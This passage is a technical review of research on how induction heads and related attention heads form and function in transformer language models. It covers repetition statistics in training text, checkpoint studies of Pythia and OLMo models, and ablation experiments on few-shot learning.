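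$$g=r\ln\frac{r}{b}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-b}$$

When $r$ is also 0.1, the earlier successor returns no more often than the bigram statistics predict, so an induction head adds nothing, however many tokens repeat. Raising $r$ from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the gain more than elevenfold. Tripling the frequency of repeats only triples the total gain, because each repeat still adds the same amount. The real value of $b$ varies by token, but for any fixed $b$ below $r$, the gain grows more than proportionally with $r$.

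The way Aoyama and colleagues generated the text exaggerates the contrast, however. When the generator completes a repeated bigram, the token it adds is itself a repeat, which creates another opportunity to complete a bigram. In a long sequence, the actual share of repeated tokens is

$$\frac{P_A}{1-P_B+P_A P_B}$$

At a nominal frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, this comes to about 53% instead of 10%, and about 47% of all tokens complete a repeated bigram. At a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, only about 9% do. Aoyama and colleagues treat such swapped settings as having the same number of repeated bigrams. Swapping the values leaves the product $P_A P_B$ unchanged, but it changes the number of repeated bigrams in the text that their procedure generates.

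This problem doesn't change their main conclusion that a few reliable repetitions help induction heads form more than many unreliable ones do. At a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, about 9% of tokens complete a repeated bigram, but no induction heads form. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, about 4% of tokens do so, and induction heads form.

The copying score gives nearly the same boundary as prefix matching, but the two scores differ on the most repetitive text. With both values at 0.9, prefix matching was very strong, but the copying score was only moderate and was lower than in some models trained on less repetitive text. Accuracy on repeated random tokens changed more gradually across the grid and was sometimes low even where both head scores were high. So a model close to the boundary can have a working induction head and still often rank another token first.

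### Natural text on the wrong side of the boundary

Aoyama and colleagues also measured frequency and reliability in four collections of real text, and these values can be compared with the boundary. The figures below use GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The "needed" columns give the reliability on the fitted boundary at each frequency.

| Collection | Frequency, 64 tokens | Reliability | Needed | Frequency, 1,024 tokens | Reliability | Needed |
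|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

CC100 falls short of the boundary at both sequence lengths, but induction heads still formed at both in the first experiment. With sequences of 64 tokens, they emerged after about 20,000 updates. The boundary therefore can't apply to natural text without modification.

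A likely reason is that natural repetition is uneven, so an induction head can be useful even when the average reliability is low. The generated text has the same reliability for every token, which Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge may not be a sensible imitation of language. In an article, almost any word can follow "the", but a surname may follow the same first name every time. Suppose that a tenth of the repeated tokens have a reliability of 0.9 and the others 0.05. The average is only 0.135, about the same as in CC100 at 1,024 tokens. By the formula for $g$, with $b$ at 0.1, a model that copies only after the reliable tokens gains about 0.18 nats per repeated token, compared with less than 0.01 if every token had a reliability of 0.135.

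*Mechanistic Data Attribution* provides independent evidence that counts of repeated pairs do not fully explain whether induction heads form. Adding training examples selected by their estimated influence on induction heads had a stronger effect than adding a control set that contained the same repeated bigrams and trigrams and accounted for entropy and subject area.

How a tokenizer splits words also affects both measures. If it splits a rare surname into three tokens, each of the first two reliably predicts the next whenever the name recurs. Tokenizers with small vocabularies split more words and so produce more repetition. For CC100 passages of 1,024 tokens, reliability is 0.17 with T5's tokenizer (about 32,000 tokens), 0.14 with GPT-2's (about 50,000) and 0.12 with Llama 3's (about 128,000). Some of the repetition that leads to induction heads therefore comes from tokenization, and training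 on whole words might give different results.

Models seem to need some repetition in their training text to form induction heads. Howe trained ten two-layer transformers on a bigram language with no deliberate repetition, and none learned induction or formed a previous-token head. In another invented language, where the previous token directly helped to predict the next one, previous-token heads appeared in all ten runs in which induction could not develop. A previous-token head can therefore form whenever the previous token is useful.

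### Building the Markov chain from scratch

The bigram statistics in the second experiment came from real text, and they could have favoured induction for reasons unrelated to repetition. In the third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues replaced them with artificial tables of transition probabilities for 10,000 tokens. They varied three properties:

- With **local dependency**, the probabilities for the next token depend on the current one. Without it, they are the same after every token.
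- With **categories**, tokens fall into groups whose members have similar successors, a little like nouns and verbs.
- The **marginal distribution** sets how common each token is overall. It was uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian (a few very common tokens and many rare ones).

Text without local dependency can't have distinct categories, because all tokens then have the same probabilities for their successors. That leaves nine types of text. Aoyama and colleagues generated each type at three settings of frequency and reliability and again trained two-layer models with a context of 64 tokens. By prefix-matching score, induction heads formed in the following cases:

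| Type of text | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local dependency and categories | None | Zipfian only | All three distributions |
| Local dependency, no categories | None | None | All three distributions |
| No local dependency | None | None | None |

Induction heads formed whenever the text combined local dependency with very frequent and reliable repetition, whatever its other properties. Neither categories nor a Zipfian distribution was necessary or sufficient, but close to the boundary where heads begin to form, they formed only in text that had both. Chan and colleagues also found a skewed distribution useful, but for combining copying with memorising. The result near the boundary comes from a single cell of the table, but it holds on all four measures, and text with bigram statistics from real text also produced heads at that setting.

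The evidence that local dependency is necessary is weaker. It appears necessary when judged by prefix matching, because no heads formed without it even at the highest repetition. But some of the models trained without it had high copying scores and did well on both measures of recall. They had evidently learned to continue repeated sequences, even though no head attended strongly to the expected position.

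Part of the explanation is that the text the models saw has local dependency, even though the underlying tables do not. When the generator follows a repeated token with one of its earlier successors, the current token affects the next one. This explains why copying was worth learning but not why prefix matching stayed low. An earlier layer might move information about the right token to another position, where a later head picks it up. Aoyama and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that these heads may use a different mechanism.

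Tables with and without local dependency also differ in conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token. It is 6.2 to 6.5 bits for the tables with local dependency, but 9.5 bits for the Zipfian table without it and over 13 for the uniform one. The models may have developed differently partly because text without local dependency is much harder to predict from stored bigrams.

### Longer contexts can help or hurt

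Induction heads emerged earlier with longer contexts in the first experiment, but in the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues they emerged later as more key-value pairs made the context longer. Lengthening the context did different things in the two experiments, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

In natural text, it has at least three effects:

1. The model sees more tokens per update, because the number of sequences stays the same.
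2. Each sequence contains more repeated bigrams, and the repetition is more reliable.
3. The relevant token may be further back and has more competitors for attention.

The first two effects should speed up emergence, and the third should slow it down. In the recall task, adding pairs does not add predictions, and the relevant key occurs only once without deliberate repetition, so almost the only effect left is that the right token is harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues explain the disagreement in much the same way.

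Doubling the context in the natural-text experiment reduces the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 35% but increases the number of tokens by 30%. Measured in tokens, longer contexts therefore delay emergence in this experiment too.

A stricter comparison would hold the number of tokens per update constant by halving the batch whenever the context doubles. The law then predicts about 16% fewer updates, or about 8% fewer with the average exponents from the three-seed runs. Most of the apparent benefit of a longer context therefore seems to come from having more tokens per update.

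Baherwani and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a synthetic task and found the opposite effect. Their sequences describe a row of cells that changes step by step. Each cell's next state depends on its own and its neighbours' current states, so the model has to attend to the right three cells in the previous row. With the number of tokens per batch held constant, wider rows led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 updates. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 updates at every width, which is strong evidence that the delay comes from learning where to attend. But the right cells are always at the same relative positions, so the task doesn't require matching tokens as an induction head does, and a longer row adds no useful repetition.

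Natural text may lie between these extremes. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness reduces the effective length of the context, because related items tend to occur close together. For example, if a name in a long document last appeared a few sentences ago, the model doesn't have to search the whole text for it.

In another series of runs, with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that induction heads emerged later again at the longest contexts. They suspect that beyond some length, more tokens and repetition stop helping while retrieval keeps getting harder, but they don't know whether the reversal is systematic. If it is, the law holds only up to moderate context lengths.

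### Earlier emergence and the final loss

Aoyama and colleagues tested whether the settings that produce induction heads earliest are also the best. They compared the emergence point, in updates, with each model's validation loss (its loss on text kept out of training) after a billion tokens. They split the validation text into passages of 64 tokens so that models with long contexts had no advantage.

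With a context of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 made induction heads emerge earlier and lowered the final loss. Larger batches raised the loss again, while the emergence point hardly moved beyond a batch size of 128. Aoyama and colleagues connect this with the critical batch size, beyond which averaging over more examples barely improves an update. When the number of tokens is fixed, increasing the batch past that size mainly reduces the number of updates.

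Induction heads can also emerge after few updates but late in the run. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, the observed emergence point comes after about 5% of the run's billion tokens. With a batch size of 512, it comes after about 43%, which leaves the model far less training to use and refine the heads.

Varying the context length at a fixed batch size also gave a V shape, but that result is harder to interpret because the test used 64-token passages. A model trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens makes fewer than 2% of its training predictions within the first 64 positions. Its higher loss on short passages may partly reflect how little it was trained on those positions, so it might compare better with the other models on longer passages.

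## What checkpoints of larger language models show

Retraining a large language model for every question would cost too much, so most of the evidence about larger models comes from saved checkpoints. A few developers publish these for their models, including Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models.

### When the heads appear

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads through the training of three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. OLMoE has seven billion but uses only about one billion per token. Each test sequence had 256 tokens and contained a random pair A B, with a second A at the end. Xu compared each head's attention to B with a baseline for other positions and counted the head as an induction head if the ratio was at least 50. By the definition in Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*,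 a ratio of 50 means B gets about 20% of the head's attention. This conversion is only rough, because some of the reported ratios are higher than that definition allows.

| Model | Tokens in the whole run | Three or more induction heads by | Previous checkpoint examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 6.3 billion | 1.1 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 23 billion | 10 billion |
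| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | 20 billion | None |

In all three models, the heads appeared within about the first 2% of training, which agrees with the results from small models. These dates are upper limits on when the heads formed. For example, OLMoE already had at least five induction heads at its earliest published checkpoint, so they could have formed at any time before that.

Xu also found an earlier sign of change in the heads that later performed induction, using a measure of how many directions a head's output varies in across the test sequences. The value is 1 if the output always lies along one direction. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, it rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, while the attention ratio was still 4 at 1.1 billion. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead because the ratio was above 50 at the next checkpoint, 6.3 billion tokens. But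 in a separate measurement at 2.1 billion tokens, the strongest head in the same model already had a ratio of 125. If this was the same head, the lead was between twofold and fourfold.

This shows that one measurement of a head rises before another. It does not show that induction heads form before the model can continue repeated text. The rise is also not specific to induction heads, because heads with quite different functions show it too.

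Xu also compared induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. In OLMo 1B, sinks made up 7% of all heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at 264 billion, long after the induction heads had formed. Xu concludes that induction comes 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks in OLMo and OLMoE. This exaggerates the gap because it compares the appearance of the first three induction heads with the point at which half of all heads are sinks. In OLMoE, sinks had already reached 10% of all heads at 41 billion tokens, only twice the token count at which induction heads were first seen.

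### Why the dates for Pythia differ

Pythia is the best family for comparing dates, because all its models use the same batch and context sizes. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, examined seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each and put the appearance of induction heads at around update 1,000. Together with the results from earlier sections, that gives four dates:

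| Source | What the date marks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Law of Aoyama and colleagues | Predicted start of the rise in prefix matching | 0.8 billion |
| Howe | Induction absent at one checkpoint, strong at the next | 1.07 to 2.1 billion |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Sharp rise in the average score of the top 2% of heads | About 2.1 billion |
| Xu | At least three heads above a fixed threshold | 6.3 billion |

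The four dates could easily describe the same event, even though the last is almost eight times the first. The law predicts when the score begins to rise, whereas a head crosses a threshold only once it is fairly strong. The wide gap in Xu's series of checkpoints adds more delay. At 2.1 billion tokens at least one head was well above the threshold, though Xu doesn't report whether three were. The rapid rise therefore probably happened mostly between 1 and 2 billion tokens.

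Differences of this size between papers do not show that induction heads form at different times in different models. To compare when they form, researchers need to use the same measure on closely spaced checkpoints of each model. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart to follow the transition, so the team trained a new 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 updates for the first 20,000.

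How easily induction heads can be detected also depends on the text used for the measurement. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, found that induction heads behave like attention sinks on ordinary text. Three of them in GPT-2 put 79% to 97% of their attention on the first token. On repeated random sequences, induction heads put 84% to 93% of their attention on the correct target. A researcher who looked only at average attention on web pages could easily miss the induction heads.

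Li also followed Pythia-410m through 13 checkpoints, measuring how much a head's attention could temporarily amplify differences between positions. In most heads, training reduced this amplification below the level expected by chance. The reduction had not begun at 1.1 billion tokens, was half complete at 8.4 billion, and continued to the end of training. Attention heads therefore keep changing long after the induction circuit has formed.

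### Early induction heads that lose the pattern

The heads that perform induction at the end of training are often not the ones that performed it first. Xu measured the overlap between the first set of heads above the threshold and the final set by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

These figures imply five early and three final heads in Pythia, and five early and four final heads in OLMoE, with two heads in both groups in each model. The ratios of OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head's ratio rose from 25 to 165. In OLMo, none of the early heads dropped out, and the overlap is low only because more heads joined later.

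The threshold affects these counts. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports three heads in Pythia's final circuit at a threshold of 50 but six at 30. Still, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100, and a fall from 165 to 3 crosses every threshold in that range.

To find out whether the heads had really stopped contributing, Xu switched groups of them off and measured the change in accuracy on the induction test, in percentage points:

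| Heads switched off | Early checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: early heads that lost the pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: early heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The Pythia heads had become attention sinks and no longer mattered for the test. In OLMoE, one of the early heads had also become a sink, and removing it lowered the score by only 0.3 points. The two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of the current token rather than to the token after it. Removing one of these alone still lowered the score by 3.1 points. Another head had been a duplicate-token head throughout training and never performed induction, but removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

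Xu explains this by treating duplicate detection as a step in the induction mechanism. That is true of the alternative arrangement reported in GPT-2 but not of the standard circuit, and the alternative needs position information that models like OLMoE do not add. The ablation is good evidence that duplicate-token heads contribute, but it doesn't show how.

Xu also concludes that the ability to perform induction stays stable while the heads responsible for it change, but the ablations suggest otherwise. Removing heads can't lower accuracy by 10 points unless accuracy was at least 10% to begin with, yet Pythia and OLMoE scored only 4% to 5% at the end of training, so both had apparently got worse at this test. That need not be a defect, since a single random pair in 256 tokens is weak evidence about what comes next, and a better language model may give it less weight.

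Each of the three models was trained only once, so what happens to any particular head may be due to chance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports six runs of a 51-million-parameter model that had to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. All six learned the task, but with different heads. In one run, removing its four retrieval heads reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect.

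How a model gets its layers also affects which heads last. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied models that start shallow and grow by duplicating blocks of layers during training. Most of the strong induction heads in the final model descended from heads that already performed induction at an early stage. Later layers evidently got these heads mostly through duplication, not by forming new ones.

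### How heads specialise

Counting heads above a threshold misses most of what changes inside a model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tracks every head in a two-layer, attention-only model that is small but was trained on natural text, part of the Pile.

Their measure describes how precisely training has had to set a head's weights. Hold the rest of the model fixed and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings for the head's weights that change the loss by less than $\epsilon$. The coefficient is

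$$\lambda=-\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

so it measures how quickly the acceptable region shrinks as the tolerance is halved. Suppose a head has only one weight, and moving it by $w$ raises the loss by $w^2$. The acceptable range has length $2\sqrt\epsilon$, which shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ when $\epsilon$ is halved, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the loss rises by $w^4$ instead, the weight needs less precision and $\lambda$ is 0.25. With ten independent weights of the first kind, it is 5. A head that stores many separate facts in its weights should therefore score higher than one that follows a simple rule.

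The heads started with similar coefficients, which then diverged. When Wang and colleagues automatically grouped the heads by their coefficient curves, the groups matched the heads' functions. The two induction heads ended with low coefficients, as expected of a short rule that works for any token. Heads that had memorised common phrases and other frequent combinations of tokens had higher coefficients, which rose with the number of combinations memorised.

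The model first learned bigrams, then longer combinations, then previous-token heads and finally induction heads. In the labelled-pair and trigger tasks, by contrast, attention to the previous token was usually the last part to form. Natural text probably reverses the order because knowing the previous token helps predict common phrases even before an induction head forms.

The measure can also be computed on a particular kind of text instead of the whole training distribution. The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on the Pile as a whole, but one had a considerably higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing each head and looking at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these predictions involved more punctuation and special characters. A prefix-matching score would not have shown this difference,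 because it is computed on random tokens, which have no subject matter.

Estimating the coefficient means sampling weights near the trained ones and recording how much the loss rises. The theory assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

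### Which heads do few-shot tasks depend on?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested this on few-shot tasks, where the prompt contains several solved examples. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, Crosbie and Shutova took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with average values. In Llama-3-8B, 3% of the heads is about 31.

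In one task, the model labels four letters "Foo" if they repeat, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The labels have no meaning, so the model has to learn from the examples. Guessing is right half the time. With ten examples, accuracy was as follows:

| Model and task | Intact | 3% of heads removed, by induction score | Only the induction pattern blocked in those heads | 3% of heads removed at random |
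|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2, letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so damage to important layers doesn't fully explain the difference. Crosbie and Shutova also blocked the induction pattern by leaving the heads in place but stopping them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In InternLM2, this did more damage than removing the heads completely.

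Removing induction heads had similar effects on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1% of induction heads reduced the benefit of having ten examples by 64%, compared with 12% for removing random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt reached a different conclusion after comparing induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt, which made the examples uninformative. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task. If this raised the probability of the correct answer, the head carried information about the task.

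Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector measures, and in seven of the models none did. But in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, so removing the top induction heads could also remove heads that carry task information.

Yin and Steinhardt then removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and did the reverse for function-vector heads. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

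The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, including any that were also function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads either, so losing those could explain some of the damage they measured. Their experiment with blocked attention partly answers this objection by showing that the heads needed to attend to tokens that had followed ones similar to the current token. But the blocked tokens included the labels, and a head could attend to a label to work out the task rather than to copy the label.

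Sparing heads has a weakness too. If a head both performs induction and carries task information, sparing it preserves both functions. The experiment shows that large models can manage without heads that mainly perform induction, but not that induction within the spared heads is unimportant.

The tasks also differ. "Foo" and "Bar" are in the prompt, so copying one of them can be enough, but in many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks the answer is a word that need not appear in the prompt. Neither study repeated the letter task while sparing function-vector heads, which would be the obvious next test. Until someone does, the best reading is that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot tasks in general, while induction heads may still be essential when the answer is in the context.

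In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues used this measure, and the result supports part of their hypothesis.

The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how a model is built. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with one grown by duplicating layers and a looped one that applied some of its layers twice. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance and predictions late in a text more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, though function-vector heads remained important.

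### Copying tokens and copying words

A literal induction head can't do the kind of copying that translation needs. The French for "potatoes" may take four tokens and the English only two, so there is no next token to copy. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words.

Feucht and colleagues wrote a sequence of random tokens twice and put a word such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", after each copy. Just before the second "waxwing", a head that copies one token at a time should make "w" more likely. A head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one position later. The researchers took each head's output at that point and inserted it into a prompt whose first half they had replaced. They scored word-copying heads by how much this increased the probability of the word's second token, and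 token-copying heads by the increase for the next token in a random sequence.

In Llama-2-7B, few heads scored highly on both token copying and word copying. The token-copying heads attended to the next token, whereas the word-copying heads, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads, attended to the end of the word. At that position, earlier layers could already have combined the word's tokens.

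Without its top token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and give synonyms. Removing the concept heads made it worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but left literal copying intact. The model could copy lists of English words in either case. With its top 32 token-copying heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence instead of copying it. With the same number removed, Llama-3-8B rewrote a loop in Python code as an equivalent one-line expression.

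The two functions were less clearly separated in other models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token-copying heads damaged translation too. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they point out that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so the two functions may not yet have separated in Pythia.

Concept heads and function-vector heads also do different things in translation. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads changed the answer's language but not its meaning. Removing either kind of head should therefore harm few-shot translation, but for different reasons.

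The usual prefix-matching test uses random tokens, so it mainly finds token-copying heads. The emergence dates above are therefore for literal copying and are weak evidence of when a model learns to copy meanings.

Retrieving a fact from a long document may depend on yet another set of heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a random passphrase in thousands of tokens of distracting text and asked the model for it. In OLMo-2-7B, 87 of the 1,024 heads (8.5%) often attended most strongly to the passphrase when the model was about to answer. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram does not claim that these are induction heads, since they attend to the passage that answers a question. Which heads qualify also depends on the test, since a stricter measure of copying identified a set that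 overlapped with this one by only 47%.

### Do function-vector heads start as induction heads?

In the Pythia models, induction scores began to rise at update 1,000, and function-vector scores at around update 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the strongest function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that declined as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

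Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism that gradually replaces it. Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector scores rose, so induction may have caused the early gains. Alternatively, heads whose induction scores fall may still perform both functions, and the scores may fall only because the heads' attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still affected performance. But the stepping-stone account doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

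The evidence for concept heads is similar but weaker. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads had been good at copying single tokens earlier in training. Feucht and colleagues found the pattern less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

Xu's results show that an induction head can also turn into an attention sink or a duplicate-token head, so a head that loses the induction pattern doesn't always gain a more advanced function. The two accounts could still overlap, because Xu tested heads only on artificial sequences and did not measure function vectors. A head that attends to the first token in these sequences might still carry task information when the prompt contains examples.

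Checkpoints can show that a head performed induction before it carried task information, but not that it needed the first function to acquire the second. The head may be in a layer where both functions are useful, or another change in the model may have caused both. A better test is to hinder induction during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a model whose training rewarded copying much less. Function-vector heads still formed in it, which suggests that they don't depend on strong induction heads.

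## Adding or removing the copying signal in natural pretraining

Checkpoints can show that few-shot ability appears after induction heads, but not that it depends on them. Three experiments came closer to testing this dependence by changing what models learn from natural text. One added artificial copies to the text. Another removed or duplicated the training samples that contribute most to induction heads. The third removed the training reward for predicting tokens the model could have copied.

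### Mixing random copies into the text

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether models get better at in-context learning if part of their training budget goes to copying examples. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts snippets between ordinary documents. Each snippet is 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again, so a model can predict 19 of the last 20 tokens by induction. A second version reverses the repeated half (A B C, then C B A), and a third picks one of the two directions at random for each snippet.

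The probability of inserting a snippet before a document starts at 50% and falls steadily to zero:

$$m(t)=0.5\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of natural tokens so far and $T$ is the planned total. On average that is one snippet for every four documents, with most of them early in training, when induction heads usually form. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, using about 20 tokens per parameter. All versions of a given size had the same number of updates and the same sequence length, so they used the same amount of computation.

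To score the heads of the finished models, Sabry and Belz used 500 random tokens written twice. At the two smaller sizes, the copies had some of the intended effect. The strongest induction heads were about three layers earlier in the 0.13B model and two layers earlier in the 0.5B model than in the same models trained only on natural text. Slightly more heads had a measurable score, too. At 1B the result was the opposite: 12 heads had a measurable score in the natural-text model, compared with 6 in the model trained on forward copies, and the natural-text model's early peaks were higher. ("Earlier" refers to depth here. Without checkpoints, nobody can tell whether the copies made the heads form sooner in training.)

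Sabry and Belz nevertheless conclude that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction-head activity. At best, this is true of the smaller models. If the copies did not strengthen induction heads at 1B, the 1B models can't show how stronger heads would affect few-shot learning.

Two features of the snippets may explain the weak effect. The first is their fixed length, which lets a head attend 20 positions back without comparing tokens. Such a head would score close to zero on the 500-token test.

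The second is that the Pile already provides many examples of copying. Based on the frequency and reliability that Aoyama and colleagues measured, about 36% of the tokens in a 1,024-token passage, or about 370, complete a pair that occurred earlier, compared with 19 in a snippet. Replacing a full natural sequence with a snippet therefore gives the model fewer examples of copying. This would fit another result at 0.13B, where raising the initial probability of forward copies from 50% to 100% reduced the number of heads scoring above 0.5 from three to one.

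The models' perplexity suggests that the snippets displaced natural text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as when choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. In a trial at 0.13B with an initial probability of 25%, perplexity was 21.8 without snippets, 23.8 with snippets that repeated 5 tokens, 23.9 with 20 tokens and 24.0 with 500. The longest snippets contain about 90 times as many tokens as the shortest but raised perplexity only slightly more, as one would expect if every snippet used up a whole training sequence. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that displaced text may explain part of their results.

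The table compares natural-text models with models trained on forward copies.

| Size | Benchmarks: natural | Benchmarks: copies | Short tasks: natural | Short tasks: copies | Perplexity: natural | Perplexity: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | 22.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 21.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.5B | 23.6% | 23.9% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| 1B | 24.2% | 23.9% | 20.0% | 15.2% | 14.1 | 14.9 |

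The 14 benchmarks are not very informative because these models are too weak for many of them. On one exam with four options per question, even the best 1B model scored 27.7%, where guessing would give 25%. The 19 short tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking the first of three items, are more informative. With ten examples in the prompt, the 1B natural-text model capitalised words correctly 54.8% of the time and the copy-trained one 33.4%.

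The 1B models trained on reversed and mixed copies scored 14.7% and 14.9% on the short tasks, about as low as the one trained on forward copies, and all three had a perplexity of 14.9. Reversed copies provide no practice at induction, so the shared deficit most likely comes from the natural text that these models missed. Reversed copies also didn't produce heads for copying backwards, and the score for such heads never exceeded about 0.04, whatever the model trained on.

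### A circuit can be present without being needed

Sabry and Belz mainly argue that a model can contain a circuit it doesn't need. An induction circuit is present if some heads find and promote the right token on a test sequence. The model needs the circuit for a task if removing those heads makes the model worse at that task. A circuit may be unnecessary because other heads can do the same job, as in Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments, or because the task doesn't involve copying. Sabry and Belz argue that developers who design synthetic training data should test whether the model needs the circuit as well as whether it has one.

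To test whether induction heads were needed, they removed the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, with a minimum of one, which always means one head per layer in models of these sizes. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the change in accuracy on the short tasks relative to the intact model, with the control in brackets.

| Trained on | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
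|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| Forward copies added | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| Reversed copies added | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| Mixed copies added | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

The natural-text model lost the most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text concentrates induction in a few essential heads, while added copies spread it over redundant ones.

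The numbers support this only weakly. At 1B, 12 of the 30 heads removed from the natural-text model had a measurable induction score, compared with 6 of 30 in the forward-copy model, so the natural-text model's larger drop may only mean that it lost more induction heads. At 0.5B, the forward-copy model had the larger drop relative to the random control (14.1 points against 10.4). At 0.13B, removing random heads raised the natural-text model's accuracy by 17%, so the differences at that size could easily be noise.

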